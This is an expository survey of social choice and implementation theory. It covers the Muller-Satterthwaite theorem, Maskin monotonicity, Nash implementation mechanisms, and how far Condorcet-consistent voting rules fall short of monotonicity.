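In *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness* (1977), Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite looked for a condition equivalent to strategy-proofness that could be stated without reference to incentives. Their condition, *strong positive association*, requires a winner x to keep winning as long as no voter moves an alternative from below x to above it. For single-winner rules and strict rankings, this is the same as Maskin monotonicity, which Maskin was using at about the same time for a different purpose.

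The condition is stronger than the ordinary idea that extra support should not hurt a winner. If x wins, it must still win however voters rearrange the alternatives above x and those below it. A voter who ranks x last may therefore submit any ballot, and x must still win. In the three-voter cycle, if a wins and voter 2 changes bca to cba, a is still last on that ballot, so a must still win. But c is now the Condorcet winner. The false ballots in the table above therefore also show, row by row, that a Condorcet-consistent function violates Maskin monotonicity.

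The equivalence between the two conditions has a short proof. First suppose that a function is strategy-proof, that x wins, and that the voters then change their ballots one at a time without moving anything from below x to above it. Suppose also that the first voter's change makes some other alternative, y, the winner. The old ballot must have ranked x above y, because otherwise a voter whose true preferences it expressed would gain by submitting the new one. The new ballot must then also rank x above y, since y did not move above x. But a voter whose true preferences are on the new ballot would then gain by submitting the old one, which strategy-proofness forbids. So x still wins after the first change and, by the same reasoning, after each later one.

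For the converse, suppose that a rule is Maskin monotonic but some voter can manipulate it. If the voter casts the true ballot, x wins. If the voter casts a certain false ballot, y wins, and the voter truly ranks y above x. Consider a ballot that ranks y first, x second and the rest in any order.

- Compared with the true ballot, this one moves nothing from below x to above it, because y was above x already. So x must win.
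- Compared with the false ballot, it moves nothing above y, because y is now first. So y must win.

A single-winner function can't elect both alternatives, so no voter can manipulate. This half of the proof requires the extra ballot to be allowed, which is why the theorem assumes that all strict rankings are allowed. The other half works for any set of allowed rankings.

The same argument applies to groups. Suppose every member of a coalition prefers y to x, and together they can replace x with y by lying. Giving each of them a ballot with y first and x second leads to the same contradiction. So on the unrestricted domain, a rule that no individual can manipulate is also safe from coalitions whose members would all gain. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) traces the link between Maskin monotonicity and group strategy-proofness to Muller and Satterthwaite's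 proof, and notes that other researchers later extended this link to problems such as allocating houses.

### From monotonicity to dictatorship

A social choice function is *unanimous* if it elects any alternative that every voter ranks first. The equivalence and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem together imply that, with at least three alternatives and an unrestricted domain, a unanimous social choice function that satisfies Maskin monotonicity is a dictatorship. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) calls this result the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem, while Klaus and Bochet, in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, use that name for the equivalence.

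Condorcet-consistent functions are unanimous, because an alternative that everyone ranks first beats every other, and with three or more voters they are not dictatorships. By Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem, none of them satisfies Maskin monotonicity. This result also covers even numbers of voters, for which the three-way cycle may not be available. Xia's *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (2021) lists the conflict with Maskin monotonicity as a special case of that theorem, and the conflict with strategy-proofness as a special case of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's.

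The theorem can also rule out requirements that seem unrelated to monotonicity. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, studied voters who give some weight to the general welfare when they rank candidates. They used Muller and Satterthwaite's work to prove that no non-dictatorial rule meeting a weak unanimity condition can guarantee the natural requirement that the winner's value to the whole electorate never falls as voters become more public-spirited.

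These results all depend on the rule naming exactly one winner, and rules that allow ties behave differently. Brandt (2010) calls the single-winner assumption "rather restricted and artificial" in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*.

### The two dictatorship theorems side by side

The dictator in Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem is much like the one in Arrow's, and Reny (2001) derived both theorems from one argument in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. The argument adapts a method that the economist John Geanakoplos published in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005), after it had circulated for some years. The method is to find a *pivotal* voter, whose change of ballot changes the outcome, and then show that this voter is a dictator.

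Every voter starts with the ranking acb, so a unanimous choice function elects a, and a social welfare function that satisfies the Pareto condition ranks a above b. We then go through the voters in order and raise b to the top of each ballot, first past c and then past a. Once every voter ranks b first, the choice function elects b and the welfare function ranks b above a. The pivot is the first voter for whom moving b past a stops a from winning, or from ranking above b. Profiles 1 and 2 are the ballots just before and just after that move.

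| Profile | Voters before the pivot | Pivot | Voters after the pivot | Choice function elects | Social ranking places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bac | abc | acb | a | a above b |
| 2 | bac | bac | acb | b | b level with a or higher, and a above c |
| 3 | bca | abc | cab | a | a above b, and b above c |
| 4 | cba | acb | cba | a | a above c, and c above b |

(Further alternatives can go directly below c on every ballot.)

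Profile 3 contains the rankings of Condorcet's cycle, and both proofs depend on it. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, each voter ranks a against b in profile 3 as in profile 1, so by pairwise IIA society again places a above b. In profile 2 everyone prefers a to c, so society places a above c. It also places b at least level with a, so b is above c. Each voter ranks b against c the same way in profile 3, so society places b above c there too. By transitivity it places a above c, although the pivot is the only voter who prefers a to c.

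For the choice function, a wins at profile 3 because neither b nor c can. If b won, it would also have won at profile 1, where each voter ranks the same alternatives below b, but it did not. If c won, it would still win after the pivot changed abc to bac, since the pivot ranks c last either way. But b wins at the resulting profile, because b won at profile 2 and no voter has since moved anything above it.

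At profile 4, a wins even though every voter except the pivot ranks c first and a last. In Arrow's version, pairwise IIA keeps a above c, and c is above b because everyone prefers c to b. For the choice function, suppose b won. Since everyone already prefers c to b, lifting c to the top of every ballot puts nothing new above b, so b would still win, but unanimity would then require c. Now suppose c won. It would still win if the voters after the pivot changed cba to cab, since c stays first for them. But at that profile a has the same alternatives below it on every ballot as in profile 3, so a wins there. Neither b nor c can therefore win at profile 4, which leaves a.

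Any profile at which the pivot ranks a first can be reached from profile 4 without anyone moving an alternative above a, so a wins at every such profile. The same argument shows that each alternative has a voter who can make it win by ranking it first. This must be the same voter for every alternative, because if two voters had this power over different alternatives and each ranked theirs first, both alternatives would have to win, and the rule names only one winner. For the social ranking, it is enough to show that the pivot's preference prevails on one pair, because pairwise IIA and the Pareto condition extend this to all other pairs, as in the proof from decisive coalitions.

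The argument for Arrow's theorem uses pairwise IIA at every step that extends a conclusion from one preference profile to another. The argument for choice functions uses Maskin monotonicity at those same steps.

Monotonicity implies a condition on pairs of alternatives. If x wins at one profile, and everyone who preferred x to y still does at a second profile, then y must not win at the second. Batteau, Blin and Monjardet proposed this pairwise condition in 1981, believing it to differ from strong positive association, which is another name for monotonicity here. Muller (1982), in *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games*, proved that the two are equivalent. Suppose monotonicity holds and y does win at the second profile. If x and y are then moved to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order between them kept, y still wins because nothing has moved above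 it. But x is now in the top two places on every ballot and has lost no support against y since the first profile, so monotonicity also requires x to win, which is impossible when the rule names a single winner. Conversely, if x wins at one profile and nothing moves above x on any ballot, the pairwise condition excludes every other alternative, so x still wins.

Unlike Arrow's condition, this one excludes y without determining the winner. Also unlike Arrow's, it has a direction, since voters who newly come to prefer x to y cannot help y. More recently, *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root* (2025) proposes a single principle that applies to choice functions and to social rankings, and derives both dictatorship results from it under suitable qualifications.

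### Manipulation as a reason for independence

Blin concluded from these results in 1976 that manipulation gave the strongest reason for requiring Arrow's independence condition, since hardly anyone could object to strategy-proofness as a goal. If the outcome between two candidates depends on where voters rank a third, voters can change that outcome by moving the third. Earlier discussions of the condition had relied on examples such as the dead candidate, which don't fit it.

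The Borda count illustrates his point. When three voters rank abc and two rank bca, b wins by 7 points to 6. If two of the first three report acb instead, a still has 6 points, b falls to 5 and c rises to 4, so a wins. These two voters still report truthfully that they prefer a to b, and misreport only how b compares with c.

Muller's pairwise condition makes the point general. Suppose a voter prefers y to x and changes the winner from x to y by lying. No one has withdrawn support from x against y, because the liar never preferred x to y. Every successful manipulation therefore violates the condition. If the false ballot still ranks y above x, the change of winner must depend on how the ballot ranks a third alternative. If it ranks x above y, then y has won despite losing this voter's support against x.

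Blin relied on a stronger result of Satterthwaite's, a one-to-one correspondence between strategy-proof voting procedures and social welfare functions that satisfy pairwise IIA and the Pareto condition. Satterthwaite had written a working paper titled *Strategy Proofness and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (1974). Kalai and Muller (1977) credit him with the first full proof of the equivalence for unrestricted preferences. Gibbard had proved one direction.

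We can construct a social ranking from a strategy-proof rule that names only a winner, provided every alternative can win. To compare x with y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which wins. By monotonicity, the winner depends only on how voters rank x against y, so the comparisons satisfy pairwise IIA. They also can't form a cycle, because if we move x, y and z to the top together and x wins, x still wins after y or z drops below the other two, so x beats both. The comparisons therefore form a ranking with the original winner at the top. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator, which gives another proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, gives a computer-checked derivation of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's.

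The profiles in this construction are unusual because all voters prefer x and y to everything else, but the theorem doesn't depend on such profiles. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, proved that a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners is still dictatorial when it is defined only on profiles where no alternative is unanimously preferred to another.

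Blin was therefore right that strategy-proofness requires independence, but this is a weaker reason for adopting Arrow's condition than he suggested. With three or more alternatives, the strategy-proof procedures in the correspondence are all dictatorships, one for each voter, and so are the social welfare functions matched with them. Someone choosing between the Borda count and minimax learns only that both can be manipulated. Independence also doesn't guarantee strategy-proofness. A function that ranks the alternatives in the reverse of voter 1's order satisfies pairwise IIA, yet voter 1 can manipulate it by reversing the ballot. Majority comparison also satisfies the condition, but when a rule has to pick a winner from a cycle, the voter who ranks that winner last can gain by misreporting. This cannot happen if every admissible profile has a Condorcet winner.

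In *Two Proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, David Schmeidler and Hugo Sonnenschein used the same connection in the opposite direction. They valued the theorem because it gives Arrow's conclusion without assuming independence. Rejecting pairwise IIA therefore doesn't avoid a dictator if one also requires strategy-proofness. This seems a better use of the theorems than Blin's, since it doesn't present independence as a way to obtain strategy-proofness, which no acceptable rule can provide.

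Blin also gave a history of the argument, in which the Academy adopted Borda's method for its elections, Condorcet pointed out how easily voters could manipulate it, and Borda replied that his system was only for honest men. In this account, Condorcet then required independence to find a method that was safe from manipulation. Blin gave no reference for the exchange, and Brian's research casts doubt on it. Blin's reading of Condorcet's probability theory as a search for a non-manipulable rule is also strained, because that theory concerns voters who try to judge correctly and sometimes fail. When Condorcet criticised Borda's method in the *Essai*, he used an example of 81 voters and assumed that every ballot was sincere.

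## Maskin's theorem on Nash equilibrium, 1977 to 1990

Only dictatorships are strategy-proof when three or more alternatives can win, so economists tried the weaker assumption that each voter correctly predicts what the others will do and responds as well as possible. In a 1977 working paper, Maskin asked which social choice rules a designer can implement under this assumption. The answer depends almost entirely on Maskin monotonicity. The paper circulated for 22 years before Maskin (1999) published it as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*.

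### The designer's problem

The designer knows which alternatives ought to win at each profile but does not know the profile. The voters know it, including one another's rankings, but they pursue their own preferences. If preferences were public, the designer could look up the right outcome, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) pointed out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. Otherwise the designer has to choose a *mechanism*, which consists of a list of messages for each voter and a function that gives an outcome for every combination of messages. Gibbard called this a game form. An ordinary election is a mechanism in which the messages are ballots.

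A combination of messages is a *Nash equilibrium* at a profile if no voter can get an outcome they rank higher by changing only their own message. A mechanism *Nash-implements* a social choice rule if, at every profile, the outcomes of its Nash equilibria are exactly the rule's winners.

The ban on other outcomes causes trouble even with two alternatives. Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority. Honest voting is a dominant strategy, so honest ballots form an equilibrium. But if all three prefer b and vote for a, that is an equilibrium too, because a voter who switches to b still leaves a ahead by 2 to 1. The ordinary majority ballot is therefore strategy-proof but does not Nash-implement majority rule. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) mentions the same difficulty for other strategy-proof rules. One could assume that voters never cast such pointless votes,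 but that would be a different theory of behaviour from Nash equilibrium.

A better mechanism can sometimes remove the bad equilibria. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) imagined an authority that must choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob know whether they care mostly about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2), but the authority does not. It wants a source that both consumers rank first or second.

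| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Suppose the authority asks both of them which state holds and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. The authority ends up tossing a coin every time. Maskin's mechanism has Alice choose a row and Bob a column instead:

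| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whichever row Alice chooses. Alice then chooses Top because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whichever column Bob chooses. Bob then chooses Right because he prefers gas to nuclear power. Each state has a single equilibrium, which produces the outcome the authority wants.

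### Maskin monotonicity stated exactly

Write Lᵢ(x, P) for the set of alternatives that voter i ranks no higher than x at profile P, including x itself. Economists call it a *lower contour set*. For a voter with the ranking bca, the set for c is {c, a} and the set for a is {a}. A social choice rule F satisfies Maskin monotonicity if the following holds for every alternative x and all profiles P and P* in its domain:

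If x ∈ F(P), and Lᵢ(x, P) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, P*) for every voter i, then x ∈ F(P*).

So whenever x wins at P but not at P*, some voter must have ranked x at least as high as some y at P and prefer y to x at P*. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this voter a "whistle-blower". In the energy example, oil is the right choice in state 1 but not in state 2. Alice is the whistle-blower because coal and nuclear power both move above oil in her ranking.

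Plurality voting violates Maskin monotonicity. In Borda's example with 21 electors, a wins with 8 first places. Suppose the six electors who rank cba change to bca. They rank a last both before and after the change, so no candidate has moved above a, but b now has 13 first places and wins.

### Why the condition is necessary

Maskin's first theorem is that every Nash-implementable rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity. If a mechanism Nash-implements F and x wins at P, then some combination of messages is an equilibrium at P with outcome x. No voter i can gain by changing only their own message, so every outcome i could bring about that way belongs to Lᵢ(x, P).

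Now let the profile change to P*, with Lᵢ(x, P) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, P*) for every voter. Everything on each voter's list is in Lᵢ(x, P*), so the voter still prefers nothing on it to x. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium at P*, and their outcome is still x. Because the mechanism implements F, x must be in F(P*).

The proof assumes nothing about the messages, the number of voters or the domain, so the result applies however the mechanism is designed. Serrano (2003) illustrates this in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* with the judgment of Solomon. Ann and Beth both claim a baby. The true mother would rather see the baby go to her rival than see it cut in half, and the false claimant has the opposite preference. If the mother is Beth instead of Ann, "Ann gets the baby" stays at the top of Ann's ranking and rises in Beth's from below cutting the baby in half to above it. Maskin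 monotonicity therefore requires a rule that gives Ann the baby when she is the mother to give it to her when Beth is the mother too. Solomon wants to give it to Beth in that case, so no mechanism can Nash-implement his rule.

When all strict rankings are allowed and at least three alternatives can win, dictatorships are the only single-winner rules that satisfy Maskin monotonicity, as Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory*. Moving from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium therefore makes no additional single-winner rules implementable in this setting.

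More rules are Maskin monotonic when ties are allowed. The *Pareto rule* elects every alternative to which no other is unanimously preferred. It is Maskin monotonic because, if x wins, then for each rival y some voter ranks x above y, and that voter still does after any change in which nothing moves above x. But the rule often eliminates few alternatives. At the three-voter cycle it elects all three, and when three voters rank abc and two rank bca it elects both a and b.

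A designer might accept a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are always winners, even if some winners are never equilibrium outcomes. Dasgupta and his co-authors distinguished this weaker aim from full implementation. It still requires Maskin monotonicity, because the outcomes that the mechanism does produce form a narrower rule. The mechanism fully implements this narrower rule, so the rule must be Maskin monotonic. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule contain no Maskin monotonic rule of this kind when there are three or more alternatives.

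The condition is even more restrictive if voters may be indifferent. Suppose a wins although voter 1 prefers b, and every other voter then becomes indifferent between a and b. Nobody has come to prefer b to a, so a must still win, even though voter 1 would gain from b and nobody would lose. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler showed in 1978 that, for this reason, no Maskin monotonic rule on the domain of all rankings with ties can always avoid such outcomes. A Maskin monotonic function that always elects a single winner must be constant on that domain. If it elected a at one profile and b at another, both would have to win when every voter ranks a and b tied at the top.

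### A mechanism for three or more voters

Maskin's second theorem is the converse of his first, with one added condition. A rule satisfies *no veto power* if an alternative is among the winners whenever all voters, except possibly one, rank it first. Maskin observed that this condition holds automatically when the outcome is a division of goods, because two people who each want the largest share never agree on the best division. Voting rules can violate it. With ballots acdb, bacd and bacd, two of three voters rank b first, but the Borda count elects a by 7 points to 6.

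With at least three voters, Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy no veto power, because an alternative that all but one voter rank first is the Condorcet winner. So Maskin monotonicity is the only one of the theorem's two conditions that these rules can fail.

By Maskin's theorem, any rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity and no veto power is Nash-implementable when there are three or more voters. The proof constructs one mechanism that works for all such rules. The mechanism has to let a lone dissenter change the outcome when the others agree on a lie, without making it profitable to contradict the truth. Asking every voter to report the whole profile and ignoring a single dissenter would not be enough, because no voter could then change a unanimous outcome alone, and every unanimous report, true or false, would be an equilibrium.

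In the version that Serrano presents, which follows a 1987 proof by Rafael Repullo, each voter's message contains an alternative, a profile and a whole number, zero or higher. Three rules fix the outcome:

1. **Agreement.** If every voter sends (x, P, 0), and x is a winner at P, the outcome is x.
2. **One dissenter.** If all voters but one send (x, P, 0), and x is a winner at P, look at the alternative y that the remaining voter j asks for. If y belongs to Lⱼ(x, P), the outcome is y. Otherwise it is x.
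3. **Integer contest.** In every other case, the voter who names the highest number gets the alternative they ask for. A fixed order of voters settles ties.

Under the second rule, a dissenter can get an alternative only if the profile announced by the others shows the dissenter ranking it no higher than x. If the three voters who all prefer b to a announce a, together with a false profile in which everyone prefers a, any of them can ask for b and get it, because the false profile ranks b below a for that voter. The unanimous lie, which was an equilibrium under the ordinary majority ballot, is therefore no longer one. If the announced profile were true, a dissenter could still get b but would prefer a.

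The general proof must show that each winner x at the true profile P* is an equilibrium outcome. If everyone sends (x, P*, 0), the outcome is x, and a single voter who deviates can trigger only the second rule. Under that rule, the voter can get only alternatives that they truly rank no higher than x, so nobody gains by deviating.

It remains to show that every equilibrium produces a winner at P*. There is one case for each rule.

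- Suppose everyone sends (x, P, 0) under the first rule, where P may be false. By dissenting, each voter j could get any member of Lⱼ(x, P). Since this is an equilibrium, j prefers none of them to x at the true profile, which means that Lⱼ(x, P) ⊆ Lⱼ(x, P*). This holds for every voter, so Maskin monotonicity makes x a winner at P*.
- Suppose the second rule applies, with j as the dissenter. Any other voter could break up the majority by naming a high number, and with at least three voters this starts the integer contest, which the voter wins. In equilibrium none of them wants to do so, so the outcome must already be the favourite of every voter except perhaps j. By no veto power, it is a winner.
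- Suppose the third rule applies. Every voter could win the contest by naming a higher number, so an equilibrium outcome has to be everyone's favourite, and no veto power again makes it a winner.

Voters can therefore lie in equilibrium under the first rule, but only when the announced winner wins under both the false profile and the true one. The 1977 paper stated this theorem without a complete proof. Steven Williams, Repullo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo each published a rigorous proof between 1986 and 1988.

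### The exact condition

Maskin monotonicity and no veto power are together sufficient for Nash implementation, but no veto power is not necessary. Suppose a group has a status quo, and the winners are all the alternatives that every voter finds at least as good as it. Each voter can block any change, so the rule violates no veto power, but Maskin and Sjostrom show that it is Nash-implementable with three or more voters. Maskin monotonicity alone is not always sufficient. In *Nash Implementation* (1990), Moore and Repullo gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

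An example from Maskin and Sjostrom shows the problem the condition has to solve. Three voters choose by majority between a and b, and c also wins if all three rank it first. This rule is Maskin monotonic but lacks the no-veto-power property, since two voters who rank c first cannot make it win. Suppose voters 1 and 2 announce a and a profile in which they prefer a to b and voter 3 ranks b first, a second and c third. Voter 3 dissents and asks for c. Because the announced profile ranks c below a for voter 3, the outcome is c.

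Now suppose voter 3's true ranking is bca and the other two truly rank c first. Voter 3 can get only a or c and prefers c, and the others already have their favourite, so the messages are an equilibrium. But c should not win, because voter 3 ranks b first. Maskin and Sjostrom call c an *awkward* outcome for voter 3. The remedy is to remove c from the alternatives that voter 3 can obtain by dissenting, which leaves only a.

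In general, y is awkward for voter i in Lᵢ(x, P) if there is some profile at which y is i's best choice from that set and every other voter's favourite overall, but y does not win. Let Cᵢ(x, P) be the set that remains after removing the awkward outcomes. The strengthened condition has the same form as Maskin monotonicity:

If x ∈ F(P), and Cᵢ(x, P) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, P*) for every voter i, then x ∈ F(P*).

This demands more of a rule because a smaller set is easier to contain, so x has to keep winning at more profiles P*. With at least three voters and a domain that includes every strict ranking, the condition is necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation. Vladimir Danilov published a version of this result in 1992, calling the condition *essential monotonicity*. Moore and Repullo's condition also covers narrower domains, where removing one awkward outcome may make another awkward, so that a designer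 has to repeat the step. Korpela (2010), in *Nash implementation theory*, later stated the full characterisation as a single condition that generalises monotonicity.

The complication disappears for many voting rules. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that, with at least three voters and all strict rankings allowed, a neutral rule is Nash-implementable if and only if it is Maskin monotonic. This holds because a neutral, Maskin monotonic rule has no awkward outcomes. Suppose x wins at P, and at another profile y is voter i's best choice from Lᵢ(x, P) and everyone else's favourite. If x and y trade places on every ballot of that second profile, x becomes voter i's best choice from the set and everyone else's favourite. No voter then ranks above x anything they ranked below it at P, so x wins by Maskin monotonicity. By neutrality, y wins before the swap. The Condorcet-consistent rules in common use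 are neutral, so under Moulin's conditions, whether they can be implemented depends only on whether they are Maskin monotonic.

### Two voters

The second rule of the mechanism fails with only two voters because, when their messages conflict, the designer cannot tell which of them has departed from the truth. With three voters, the designer can identify a single deviator.

Suppose messages m₁ and m₂ are meant to produce a at profile P, and messages n₁ and n₂ are meant to produce b at profile P*. If voter 1 sends m₁ and voter 2 sends n₂, either voter 2 has deviated at P or voter 1 has deviated at P*. The outcome has to deter both deviations, so voter 2 must rank it no higher than a at P and voter 1 must rank it no higher than b at P*. There may be no such alternative. In an economy the designer can usually find one by giving people few goods or none, but in an election the outcome must be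 one of the candidates.

Maskin proved, as did Hurwicz and Schmeidler, that if there are two voters and every strict ranking is allowed, a Nash-implementable rule that never elects an alternative when both voters prefer another is a dictatorship. For any alternative a, one of the voters must be able to obtain a whatever message the other sends. If neither could, voter 1 would have a message that prevents voter 2 from obtaining a, and voter 2 would have one that prevents voter 1 from obtaining it. Together these messages produce some other outcome x. If both voters rank a first and x second, neither can improve on x, so x is an equilibrium outcome although both prefer a, which contradicts the assumption. The voter who can always obtain a given alternative must be the same for all alternatives, because if one voter could always obtain a and the other could always obtain b, there would be no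 equilibrium when each ranked their own alternative first.

Alice and Bob escape this result because the authority faces only two profiles. Moore and Repullo also found the exact condition for two people, which they thought was the more important part of their work because most applications to contracts and bargaining involve two parties. Later results for two people have been mostly discouraging. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) calls two-person implementation "hard" and cites Hannu Vartiainen's finding that no symmetric, Pareto-optimal bargaining solution is Nash-implementable.

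### The objection to integer contests

Many economists have found the third rule of Maskin's mechanism unnatural, because committees don't settle disagreements by asking who can name the highest number. The deeper complaint is about how this contest removes unwanted equilibria. If voters disagree about the best alternative, each can always name a higher number than the others, so no set of numbers is stable. The theory therefore implies that voters will not end up in such a contest, but it doesn't describe what they would do in one.

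Maskin and Sjostrom avoid the endless bidding with a finite contest in which each of n voters names a number from 1 to n. The remainder when the sum is divided by n determines whose request succeeds. Any voter who knows the other numbers can choose one that makes their own request succeed, so the proof works as before. But the proof covers only equilibria in which voters send definite messages. If some voters choose at random, another voter may not know whether a request will enter the contest or count as lone dissent, and may keep quiet for fear of a bad outcome under the second rule. The original mechanism can therefore have random equilibria that produce the wrong winners. Maskin fixed this by having each voter also submit a plan stating what they would request for every possible agreement among the others. Naming a high number is then safe, but this version again requires numbers without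 limit.

Serrano defends integer games differently, as "just a method of proof". The aim is to find out which rules can be implemented, so the mechanism has to work for every rule and every setting, and a designer with a particular application can look for something simpler. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) likewise describes the mechanism as a highly general construction for a proof. Some designs are simpler. Saijo showed that each voter needs to report only their own ranking and one neighbour's, and Maskin's two-by-two table for Alice and Bob has no numbers in it. Still, if the only known mechanism for a rule includes an integer game, the theorem gives little reason to expect the rule to work in practice.

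The objection does not affect the first theorem, which is the one that matters for Condorcet's programme, because the proof that Maskin monotonicity is necessary does not depend on any particular mechanism. The assumption that voters know one another's rankings is a more serious limit on both theorems. Serrano considers it most reasonable for small groups whose members are well informed about each other, which describes some committees but no national electorate.

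### Maskin monotonicity and pairwise IIA

Pairwise IIA and Maskin monotonicity both require part of the result to stay the same between two profiles when voters leave certain rankings unchanged. For pairwise IIA, that part is the social ranking of a pair, and for Maskin monotonicity it is a winner. The table starts from the cycle abc, bca, cab, with a assumed to be a winner or at the top of the social ranking. One voter then changes a ballot.

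| Change of ballot | Under Maskin monotonicity | Social comparison that pairwise IIA allows to change |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 2: bca to cba | a must still win | b against c |
| Voter 2: bca to bac | a must still win | a against c |
| Voter 1: abc to bac | a may lose | a against b |

The conditions agree in the first row, where no voter's preference between a and any other alternative has changed, so pairwise IIA also keeps a at the top. In the second row, a has gained support against c. Maskin monotonicity requires that a still be chosen, while pairwise IIA would allow c to overtake it. In the third row, a has lost support against b. Maskin monotonicity imposes nothing in this case, but pairwise IIA still fixes how a and b each compare with c.

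Neither Maskin monotonicity nor pairwise IIA implies the other, even if we take the alternatives at the top of a social ranking as its winners. The function that reverses voter 1's ranking satisfies pairwise IIA but violates Maskin monotonicity, because the alternative voter 1 ranks last wins, then loses if voter 1 moves it to the top. Conversely, the function that ranks all the winners under the Pareto rule level at the top and everything else level below them satisfies Maskin monotonicity in its choice of winners but violates pairwise IIA. Under this function, a and b tie when the ballots are abc, abc and bac, but a ranks above b when they are acb, acb and cba, because everyone now prefers c to b. No voter has changed their preference between a and b.

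Pairwise IIA does make the top alternatives Maskin monotonic if added support for x against y can never lower x relative to y in the social ranking. If x was at least as high as every rival, and no rival has gained support against it, then x stays at least as high as all of them.

Arrow and Maskin also introduced their conditions for different reasons. Arrow proposed independence of irrelevant alternatives as a requirement on acceptable social rankings, and someone who thinks c's place on the ballots is relevant to how society ranks a and b can reject it. Maskin derived monotonicity from the definition of Nash implementation. If a rule violates monotonicity, no mechanism has Nash equilibria that produce the rule's winners at every profile, even if a person sees nothing wrong with the rule.

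## How far Condorcet-consistent rules fall short of Maskin monotonicity, 1995 to 2021

Some rules that allow ties, such as the Pareto rule, satisfy Maskin monotonicity without being dictatorships. With at least three voters, at least three alternatives and no ties on the ballots, a Condorcet-consistent rule can also satisfy it by declaring enough ties at profiles without a Condorcet winner, but only if there are exactly four voters and three alternatives.

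### The clash when ties are allowed

The ballot changes that prove the impossibility for single-winner rules at the cycle abc, bca, cab also prove it for rules that allow ties, because Maskin monotonicity applies to each tied winner separately. Suppose a is among the winners, alone or tied. If voter 2 changes bca to cba, no alternative rises above a, so a must still win. But c is now the Condorcet winner and must win alone. Hence a can't win at the cycle, and matching swaps by voters 3 and 1 exclude b and c respectively. A social choice rule must elect at least one alternative, so no rule is both Maskin monotonic and Condorcet-consistent.

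Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings again extends the argument to all larger odd numbers. For even numbers, the argument starts with six voters who form two copies of the cycle. If both voters who rank a last swap b and c, c beats both a and b by 4 to 2. Any further alternatives can go at the bottom of every ballot. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) lists suitable profiles for every number of voters from three upwards except four.

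### The majority that guarantees victory

The clash leaves open how much of Condorcet's principle a Maskin monotonic rule can keep. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, an alternative that 51 of 100 voters rank first is certain to win alone. Amorós (2008), in *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity*, asked how many first places a monotonic rule must demand before it can give the same guarantee. He called the smallest sufficient number the rule's *unequivocal majority*. For n voters and m alternatives, with at least three of each, he proved that the lowest value any Maskin monotonic rule can achieve is

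n* = n − ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. For 100 voters the formula gives:

| Alternatives | First places that guarantee sole victory |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 100 or more | 100 |

If there are at least as many alternatives as voters, a Maskin-monotonic rule can guarantee a win only for an alternative that every voter ranks first. For example, when a committee of seven chooses among seven applicants, such a rule can't guarantee the job to an applicant whom six members rank first.

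The proof starts with a lemma. Suppose a Maskin monotonic rule always elects an alternative as sole winner if k voters rank it first. Then whenever a wins, no rival b can have k voters who prefer it to a. If b did, those voters could move b to the top of their ballots. They already ranked b above a, so no alternative would have risen above a, and a would still have to win. But b would now have k first places and would have to be the sole winner.

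Amorós then used a cycle to find a lower bound on k. Suppose 34 voters rank abc, 33 rank bca and 33 rank cab. The 66 voters who don't rank a first all prefer c to a. Similarly, 67 voters prefer a to b and 67 prefer b to c. If 66 first places guaranteed victory, the lemma would exclude all three alternatives, so a monotonic rule can guarantee victory only to alternatives with at least 67. The same argument works in general when the voters are divided as evenly as possible among the m rotations of one ranking. Each alternative then has a rival that is above it on every ballot except those that rank it first. At most ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋ + 1 voters rank the alternative first, so at least n* − 1 prefer the rival.

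Some rule must also achieve the bound. Amorós's rule elects every alternative x unless n* or more voters prefer the same rival to x.

- It always elects somebody. With n voters and m alternatives, at least one alternative has ⌊(n − 1)/m⌋ + 1 first places, which leaves at most n* − 1 voters who could prefer any rival to it.
- It is Maskin monotonic, because if nothing rises above x, the number of voters who prefer a given rival to x cannot grow.
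- If n* voters rank a first, they all prefer a to each other alternative, so a wins alone.

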